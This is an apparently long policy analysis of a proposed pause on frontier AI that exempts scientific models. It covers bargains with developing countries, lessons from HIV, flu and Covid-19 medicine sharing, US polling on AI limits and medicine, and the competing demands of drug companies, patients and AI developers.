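Rules that allow faster clinical trials are probably the most valuable thing a government could offer large drug makers. Such rules could shorten development even if AI stopped improving, and the companies want them anyway. The government would need to be careful, since patients have already received drugs approved on weak evidence. Speeding up enrolment and paperwork would be safer than accepting less proof that a drug works.

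The companies' annual reports may provide the first hard evidence of their views. US securities rules require listed companies to describe the main risks to their business, so if a pause became likely, drug makers would have to consider whether to include the loss of general models.

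## Could the exemption be a bargain with developing countries?

Few developing countries have a company that a pause on frontier AI would stop. But they could weaken a pause later by hosting companies that wanted to escape it, so its supporters may need to offer them something. Under one bargain, their governments would accept limits on frontier AI in return for access to the exempt scientific models, computing power and a share of the resulting medicines. Past health agreements suggest that poorer countries should trust such an offer only if companies and rich governments sign binding contracts before anyone needs the medicines.

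### What developing countries have asked for

An early statement of these demands is the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution that China proposed and the United States supported. China's ambassador said it was a response to the widening gap in AI between rich and poor countries, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular UN dialogue. They also asked the UN to develop options for a voluntary fund to build AI skills and infrastructure.

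In February 2026, 90 countries endorsed a declaration at India's AI Impact Summit. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists the United States and China among them. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

These agreements contain almost no obligations. In the Indian declaration, governments only "take note of" a charter for sharing AI resources, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. The 2024 resolution encourages the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", so the technology's owner can refuse. The South Centre, an intergovernmental research body for developing countries, called for mandatory technology transfer and a Global Fund on AI in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue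 on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

The exemption alone would meet hardly any of these demands:

| Demand | What developing countries want | What the exemption alone gives | What a bargain would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Money for machines, electricity and connections | Nothing | Machines, or guaranteed time on them |
| Models | Open models they can adapt to local needs | Permission to use scientific models | Free access to those models |
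| Skills | Training, technical help and joint laboratories | Nothing | Funding for courses and research posts |
| Data rights | Control of national data and a fair share of the gains | Nothing | Contracts that exchange data for medicines or money |
| A voice in decisions | An equal part in writing the rules | Nothing | Votes on limits and exceptions |

The Geneva meeting's co-chairs saw growing agreement that countries must build "capacity, not access alone", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A free genome model is of little use to a university without reliable electricity or anyone trained to run the model.

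*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) draws on interviews with officials, developers and others about AI that anyone may use. Interviewees from developing countries wanted tools that were designed for particular fields and worked in local languages. The exemption would allow a narrow model that detects crop disease or tuberculosis, but a strict version would not allow a chatbot that explains the result in Hausa.

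Data may be these countries' best bargaining chip. Progress in biological AI depends heavily on new data, and people of African ancestry make up only a few per cent of the participants in large genetic studies. A company that wants its model to work for everyone needs data from people in these countries, and their governments could ask for medicines in return.

### How the trade would work

A treaty could connect the limits to the benefits in five steps:

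1. The United States, China and other countries with advanced AI halt frontier training. Every member agrees not to host it and declares any large collection of AI chips.
2. An international body keeps copies of exempt scientific models. Scientists in member countries can use them free, with extra checks for models that could help someone make a weapon.
3. Leading countries pay for shared computing centres and for people to run them.
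4. Companies that train on a member's health data, or use the shared models, sign contracts in advance. If they develop a medicine, they must license it to low-cost manufacturers or reserve part of the supply for members.
5. Governments and companies that fail to deliver lose money they have already deposited. Countries that break the limits lose access to the machines.

The treaty draft from MIRI's Technical Governance Team contains a partial version of such an offer. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting countries with security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and using sanctions where incentives fail. They also expect that without global enforcement, the next-closest country would catch up with a paused United States and China in a couple of years, which gives those two countries a reason to offer these incentives.

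The chips would be fairly cheap. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, a centre with 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about $32 million of hardware. It could train a model as large as Evo 2 in about three and a half weeks, if the treaty's technical body granted an exception to the compute limit. Ten such centres would need about $320 million of chips, less than 5% of the $7.1 billion that Isomorphic Labs raised in its two 2026 funding rounds. Buildings, electricity and staff would cost extra. Inspectors would have to monitor the centres anyway under MIRI's draft, so the same sites could provide both benefits and verification.

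However, the countries best able to host a rival AI project are not the ones that most need medicines. The United Arab Emirates has money and data centres, while Mozambique has neither. Leading countries might make a private deal with the Emirates and ignore Mozambique. Offering the same scheme to every member would make it harder to leave poorer countries out.

### Researchers' proposals for sharing AI's benefits

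Several academic proposals would offer countries access to AI in return for accepting rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which Bengio co-wrote, describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or buy useful AI for people whom companies neglect. Countries that agreed to stricter regulation could get its safe technology. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a treaty whose members would share the benefits of a joint project to develop advanced AI. The exemption could deliver some benefits sooner than these projects, because narrow scientific models already exist.

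The leading countries might gain too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Claire Dennis and colleagues' suggestion that sharing AI could appeal to countries that want a larger share of the world market. It also describes a penalty that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed, under which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Poor countries could see that as coercion, especially if they had no part in setting the certification standard.

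Debt relief might be more attractive to developing countries than access to exempt models. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends special development funds, AI bonds and debt relief for countries that meet targets for building technical capacity. A pause treaty could also offer debt relief to countries that comply. The relief would be valuable even if no exempt model ever discovered a drug, and a creditor could not easily take it back. But finance ministries would have to approve it, which might be harder than getting a laboratory to share a model.

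### How similar promises worked in health

#### HIV drugs

Cheap HIV drugs reached poor countries partly because those countries could act without the patent owners' permission. In 2000 a year of combination treatment cost about $10,000 per patient. In early 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350. That November, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) declared in Doha that its patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. They confirmed that a government could license a generic manufacturer even if the patent owner objected.

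The Doha declaration worked because factories and money were available. India did not grant product patents on medicines until 2005, so its companies already knew how to make the drugs. The Global Fund and the US programme PEPFAR then paid for treatment on a large scale, and more than 30 million people now take HIV drugs.

Countries without factories got much less from the legal change. In 2003 the WTO created a procedure for them to import generics made under a compulsory licence. It was so cumbersome that only Rwanda has received medicine through it, in two shipments from Canada. Donor money was also easy to withdraw. When the United States froze foreign aid in January 2025, clinics in several countries had to interrupt HIV services.

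#### Indonesia's flu samples

By early 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country, and vaccine makers needed Indonesian virus samples. The government stopped sending them to the WHO's network after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. It feared that Indonesians would supply the virus and then be unable to afford the vaccine.

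The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. Companies that use the WHO's flu network contribute a total of $28 million a year. Vaccine makers that receive samples also sign contracts to provide benefits, which for many include a share of their vaccine output in a pandemic. Companies have paid most of the money, but no flu pandemic has tested the vaccine contracts.

A country could use its health data in a similar way, but Indonesia's refusal made a dangerous virus harder for scientists to track. Withholding genetic data from AI developers could likewise slow research on the diseases of the people it was meant to help.

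#### Covid-19 vaccines

During Covid-19, richer countries promised to share vaccines that their own citizens also wanted. COVAX, a scheme run by the WHO and its partners, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half. Rich governments bought much of the early supply directly from manufacturers before COVAX had enough money to compete. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian company, and India restricted exports in March 2021 as infections rose at home.

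Changing the patent rules took too long to help. India and South Africa proposed a waiver in October 2020, and the WTO agreed on a narrow version 20 months later, after supply shortages had eased. An AI bargain that promised a share of future medicines "when available" could fail in the same way. To avoid that, companies would have to reserve doses in advance and spread production across several countries.

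#### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments tried to solve this problem in the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding text that the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. Countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests, including at least 10% as donations.

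Countries cannot yet ratify the agreement because they have not finished the annex that would put this exchange into practice. In June the WHO published an *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urging them to complete it. Countries now aim to finish it by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). At the September talks, they still had not agreed on which pathogens to include, which laboratories and databases could take part, or how an advisory group would report (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026).

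Delaying ratification protects poorer countries from handing over samples before they know what they will get in return. Supporters of an AI pause may feel they cannot wait that long. One solution is for the United States and China to pause first and negotiate the wider bargain afterwards. If Scher and colleagues are right, the two countries would have about two years before another country caught up, which is less time than governments have already spent negotiating over pandemics.

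### Could a pause lock in today's inequality?

Pakistan has made this objection most directly. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council in September that a few countries might set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back. A safety policy could then become a strategy of "technological exclusion", according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

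MIRI's draft is vulnerable to this criticism. Its executive council would begin with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues would let it add countries with significant power or leverage over AI, but most African countries would have neither. Companies in the leading countries could also keep models more capable than those newcomers would be allowed to build.

Suppose an Indian laboratory wanted to train a language model from scratch:

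| Project | Training compute | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| New model with 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| New model with 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring by coalition authorities |
| Existing 70-billion-parameter model, 100 billion extra tokens in local languages | 4.2 × 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring by coalition authorities |

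India could therefore adapt a foreign model to Hindi or Tamil but could not build a large one of its own. Many governments would find that arrangement useful, but India would probably resent it. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

Supporters of a pause can reply that inequality might grow faster without one, since leading companies can spend far more each year than most governments. A limit would give others time to reach it. But they would need chips, and MIRI's draft also includes export controls on chips.

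The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a similar bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Most countries joined, but India refused because it considered the treaty discriminatory. Pakistan never signed either, and both countries built nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would be fairer in one respect, because it would stop the leading countries' frontier training too. Giving developing countries a vote on future limits and exceptions would make it fairer still.

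### Economic growth or scientific tools

Many governments want AI for farming, schools and public services as well as medicine. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." A set of protein models would not satisfy a government that hopes AI will raise incomes throughout the economy.

How much growth a pause would prevent is very uncertain. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over a decade under the right conditions, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Losing all of that would mean losing roughly one year of the region's ordinary growth. The same article reports a much bolder claim from the World Bank, that AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade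 if they first close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills.

A pause would not prevent anyone from building power lines or training teachers. Much of the early gain would also come from existing models, so the bargain should protect access to today's general models. Supporters would then have to accept the risks of that access, as they would for biomedical researchers. If the World Bank is right and later gains depend on much better AI, countries such as Nigeria would still lose a great deal.

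### Turning models into medicines

South Africa's experience during Covid-19 shows that scientists can have a vaccine design and still be far from supplying the vaccine. A WHO-backed centre in Cape Town used public information to make its own version of Moderna's vaccine, without Moderna's help. It produced laboratory batches in early 2022 but still had to test the vaccine and develop large-scale production. Africa imports about 99% of the vaccines it uses. An AI-designed vaccine would face the same shortage of factories, so a bargain has to include manufacturing contracts and money for trials.

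Some narrow models can help with much less new infrastructure. In 2021 the WHO recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis as an alternative to a human reader when screening people aged 15 or older. The software is valuable where radiologists are scarce, although clinics still need an X-ray machine, a confirming test and drugs. Supporters of the bargain could offer it immediately, while new drugs went through years of trials.

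Companies might also use exempt AI mainly on diseases common in rich countries. Tuberculosis kills more than 1.2 million people a year, mostly in poorer countries that cannot pay high prices. Better models would lower the cost of searching for a drug but would not create a profitable market for that drug.

Donors have solved this problem before by promising to buy a product that meets agreed standards. In 2009 they committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Manufacturers received a higher price for early doses and agreed to sell later ones for no more than $3.50 each. Poor countries began receiving a new vaccine within about a year of its introduction in the United States. The same method could reward a company that used an exempt model to develop a tuberculosis drug. But it worked in 2009 partly because companies already had suitable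 vaccines or were close to having them, so donors would also need to pay for earlier research.

### Which governments might accept

No government listed below has responded to this offer. Jahangir and Hendrix report the governments' September positions, and the last column is an inference from those positions.

| Country | Position on AI | Likely response to the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously but fears exclusion | Open to it with a real vote |
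| Bangladesh | Wants technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Open to it if funding is firm |
| DR Congo | Supports a capacity fund and links AI to its cobalt | Open to it, with minerals as leverage |
| South Africa | Wants Africa to help set the rules and to process more of its own minerals | Open to it if local industry benefits |
| Barbados | Wants every state to help shape the rules | Depends on voting rights |
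| India | Wants countries to develop their own models | Opposed to a low compute limit |
| Nigeria | Rejects an approach centred on danger | Sceptical, unless growth is protected |
| Argentina | Opposes regulating AI in advance | Probably opposed |

Even if the countries in the table agreed, the leading AI powers would have to agree too. According to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. He also said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that the UN Dialogue cannot impose limits on either the United States or China.

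China is already offering developing countries an alternative through its World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Pakistan has joined as a founding member. Countries can also download Chinese open-weight models. An offer tied to a pause would have to include something they cannot easily get from China, such as guaranteed medicines or debt relief.

Governments that want frontier AI under control could start providing some of the benefits before a pause. Finland and Norway launched an appeal in September for testing and common standards, and 22 leaders supported it. Those countries could pay for one scientific computing centre in Africa and sign purchase contracts for a tuberculosis drug. If they opened the centre on time and honoured the contracts, other governments would have a reason to believe the larger offer.

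## Does the public want this trade, and can the groups' demands be met together?

American polls find that large majorities support both limits on superintelligence and some role for AI in developing medicines, which is roughly what a pause with an exemption offers. But no pollster appears to have asked about the exemption itself, or about accepting slower cures in return for a lower risk of catastrophe. Most of the organised groups could probably accept a deal that kept today's general models and agents in use, but they would still disagree about whether to allow more capable agents.

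### Limits on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of today's AI, signed the statement. It opens with "Innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity" (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 2025). Its supporters therefore already distinguish useful tools from the systems they want to ban, although they do not draw the line at agency.

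The Future of Life Institute also polled 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted developers either to hold off on superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or never to build it at all. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for such limits and described the technology to respondents before asking, so the wording may have favoured its position.

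In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, so the questions that made voters choose between policies are more informative. Voters preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%.

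A pause therefore competes with regulation for public support. An exemption might win over some voters who chose standards because a ban seemed too sweeping, but the poll did not test this. A future poll could offer a pause, a pause with the exemption, and mandatory standards as separate options.

Many people who want limits are not thinking about extinction. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 and found that the most common worry was job loss, at 64%. Respondents mentioned criminal use and surveillance more often than AI "going rogue". When asked to choose up to three ways to make sure AI serves humanity, 44% picked putting safety before growth and 27% picked slowing development.

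### AI in medicine

Support for AI in drug discovery is broad but mild. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025. Two-thirds of those asked about developing new medicines wanted AI to play at least a small role, close to the share for detecting financial crime and far above the 27% for governing the country. Of the 2,505 people asked about medicines, 31% wanted AI to play a big role, 35% a small one and 18% none (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel W173*, 2025).

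People are warier when AI comes closer to their own treatment. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Respondents split almost evenly over whether such uses would make patients' health better (37%) or worse (36%). In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 81% wanted both an AI and a human to read medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate than people, and 3% wanted the AI alone.

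These answers fit an exemption for systems that advise people and leave the decisions to them. But they concern clinics, and few respondents probably had a view on whether an AI should choose a laboratory's next experiment.

Opponents of a pause can appeal to a popular hope. In Anthropic's survey, 48% of respondents put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, 12 points ahead of anything else on a list of 17. But many Americans may not expect to lose much from a pause of a few years. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of Anthropic staff. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, surveyed in August 2026. If AI produced a famous cure, more of the public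 might come to share the staff's expectations, and they would then see more to lose from a pause.

### Slower cures for lower risk

The poll question closest to the real trade comes from the 2025 Axios Harris poll, reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). It found that 77% of Americans wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted fast development, even if that led to mistakes. But a "breakthrough" could mean a better phone, and few people would choose an option that mentions mistakes. The question also didn't quantify the delay or the danger.

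Other polls cover different costs. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% would keep rules for AI safety and security even if development slowed, while 9% would put speed first. In a Fox News poll that December, eight in ten registered voters chose careful development over rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even if it might give China the lead.

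Americans say they would give up speed, and perhaps an advantage over China, for safety, but nobody has asked whether they would give up a cancer drug. A dying relative is a much more personal loss than a lower national ranking, and support could fall sharply if a poll question mentioned that kind of loss.

Bostrom's reasoning implies that older Americans lose most from delay. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers favoured going slowly. Yet Yam and colleagues found that people aged 65 and over were more hopeful than younger adults about AI in healthcare: 42% expected it to improve patients' health and 26% expected it to make it worse. Among adults under 30, 31% expected improvement and 45% expected the opposite. These results come from different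 polls, so the same people may not hold both views, but older voters seem especially likely to support an exemption.

### AI developers who want the option to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement asks for the means to slow down later, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it does not call for a stop or a pause.

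Some signatories think slowing down is compatible with medical progress. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, wrote that people can capture AI's benefits, including cures, while managing its risks, if they build tools to pace "the riskiest capabilities" before those tools are needed. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing has to be international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

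OpenAI's leaders have also expressed support for pacing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that pacing more capable models was "in everyone's interest", and that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording. The company's own statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

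This support weakens the opportunity-cost objection, because some of the people who promise cures from AI also want the ability to delay it. It does less to support the exemption, because the staff statement is about AI that automates AI research. A limit based on that statement could still allow a scientific agent to search for drugs, but a pause that exempts only non-agentic AI would stop that agent. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer the limit that allows such agents. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions with the company's general model, and Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) describes a similar interest at OpenAI.

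### What each group would require

No group has published its terms for the exemption, so the entries below are inferences from each group's record and interests. "Approval" means permission to build or use a new AI system.

| Group | Systems covered | Today's general models | Ownership of results | Speed of approval | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | Narrow and general models; many want agents | Keep, at low cost | Freedom to publish | Whole classes at once | Mostly other scientists |
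| Patient groups | Anything that may produce a treatment | Keep, including chatbots | Affordable medicines | Weeks in urgent cases | Seats for patients |
| Drug companies | Narrow models and agents | Keep | Exclusive patents, private data | Whole classes at once | Existing medicines regulators |
| Developing countries | Open models they can adapt | Keep, in local languages | Shared licences or reserved supplies | As fast as in rich countries | A vote on the rules |
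| AI developers | General models and agents used for science | Keep selling them | Income from models and drugs | Fast, and equal for all rivals | Rules that bind every rival |
| Pause advocates | Narrow models; some would add Scientist AI | Restrict or monitor | Little interest | Only after safety checks | Inspectors independent of companies |

Every group except the pause advocates wants to keep today's general models, which the exemption does not cover. Supporters who offered only the exemption would be offering these groups their second choice.

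### Agents

Researchers and companies have good reasons to want the exemption to include scientific agents. But an exemption for agents that keep improving would lose its safety rationale, because the planning and coding skills they use for science could also help automate AI research. No compromise on such agents would therefore satisfy both sides.

A compromise on today's agents is possible. The law could freeze them at their current level and let scientists run them through monitored services, with a person approving the work at intervals. The length of the interval matters a great deal. Suppose an agent runs 100 analyses of one minute each, and a person takes ten minutes to give approval:

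| Rule | Total time |
|---|---|
| No approval | 100 minutes |
| One approval for the whole batch | 110 minutes |
| Approval before every analysis | 1,100 minutes |

Batch approval takes the scientist only 10% more time. The system is still an agent during the batch, so the rule would also have to limit what it can do, for instance by cutting off its internet access and blocking work on AI training.

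AI developers would lose most from this arrangement because they could not sell better agents, and patients whose treatments depend on better agents would lose too. Pause advocates would have to accept imperfect monitoring. Large drug companies would probably lose less for now, because narrow models can do much of the AI work in early discovery. Companies still used AI mainly at that stage, where its strength is finding patterns in biology and chemistry, according to a June 2026 Citi Research survey of 50 US-based executives reported in The Standard's *AI adoption hits 72 percent in pharmaceutical R&D*.

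### Exclusive or shared rights

Drug companies want exclusive rights to medicines they discover with exempt AI, while poorer countries want to make or buy those medicines cheaply. These demands conflict less than they seem to, because companies earn most of their money in rich countries. A company could keep its exclusive rights there and license generic manufacturers to supply poorer ones.

Gilead did this in 2024 with lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV. It licensed six manufacturers to sell generic versions in 120 mostly poorer countries, but left out Brazil, where volunteers had helped test the drug. Middle-income countries would probably lose out under a similar AI bargain, since they are too rich to qualify for the cheap licence but would struggle to pay the full price. A treaty could reduce the unfairness by guaranteeing a licence to any country that supplied patients or health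 data.

The duty to license would also need a limit. Companies might accept it in return for free models, public computing time or national health data. They would oppose it for drugs they had discovered with their own models and data, and developing countries would probably have to give up their claim to those drugs.

### Narrow or broad coverage

Pause advocates want few exceptions, while patient groups want any system that might help. The advocates also disagree among themselves about whether to allow a general system such as Scientist AI.

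The law could begin by exempting narrow models and add general non-agentic systems once they passed published tests. The delay would hurt patients who need discoveries from a general system in the first years, and LawZero would have to get Scientist AI through the tests before laboratories could use it. Pause advocates would be worse off if companies persuaded regulators to make the tests easy.

Patient groups have some reason to accept this sequence, since no finished Scientist AI exists for them to lose. They would have less reason if the system were ready before the tests were written.

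### Bargaining with groups and losing the voters

A deal that satisfied the organised groups could disappoint the public. Keeping today's general models and agents would let companies go on using them to replace office workers, and job loss is the danger Americans mention most. Legislators could reserve these models for science and healthcare, but AI developers would then lose most of their customers, and other industries would lose tools they already use.

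The public also distrusts most of the bodies that might run the exemption. In Anthropic's survey, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI develops, 20% trusted the federal government, 20% trusted international bodies and 43% trusted independent experts, the highest share. A panel of independent scientists, with seats for patients and developing countries, would therefore start with more public trust than a government agency or an industry body. Drug companies would have to show confidential data to outsiders. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China would also have to give up their vetoes over medical exceptions, which neither government has shown any sign of wanting to do.
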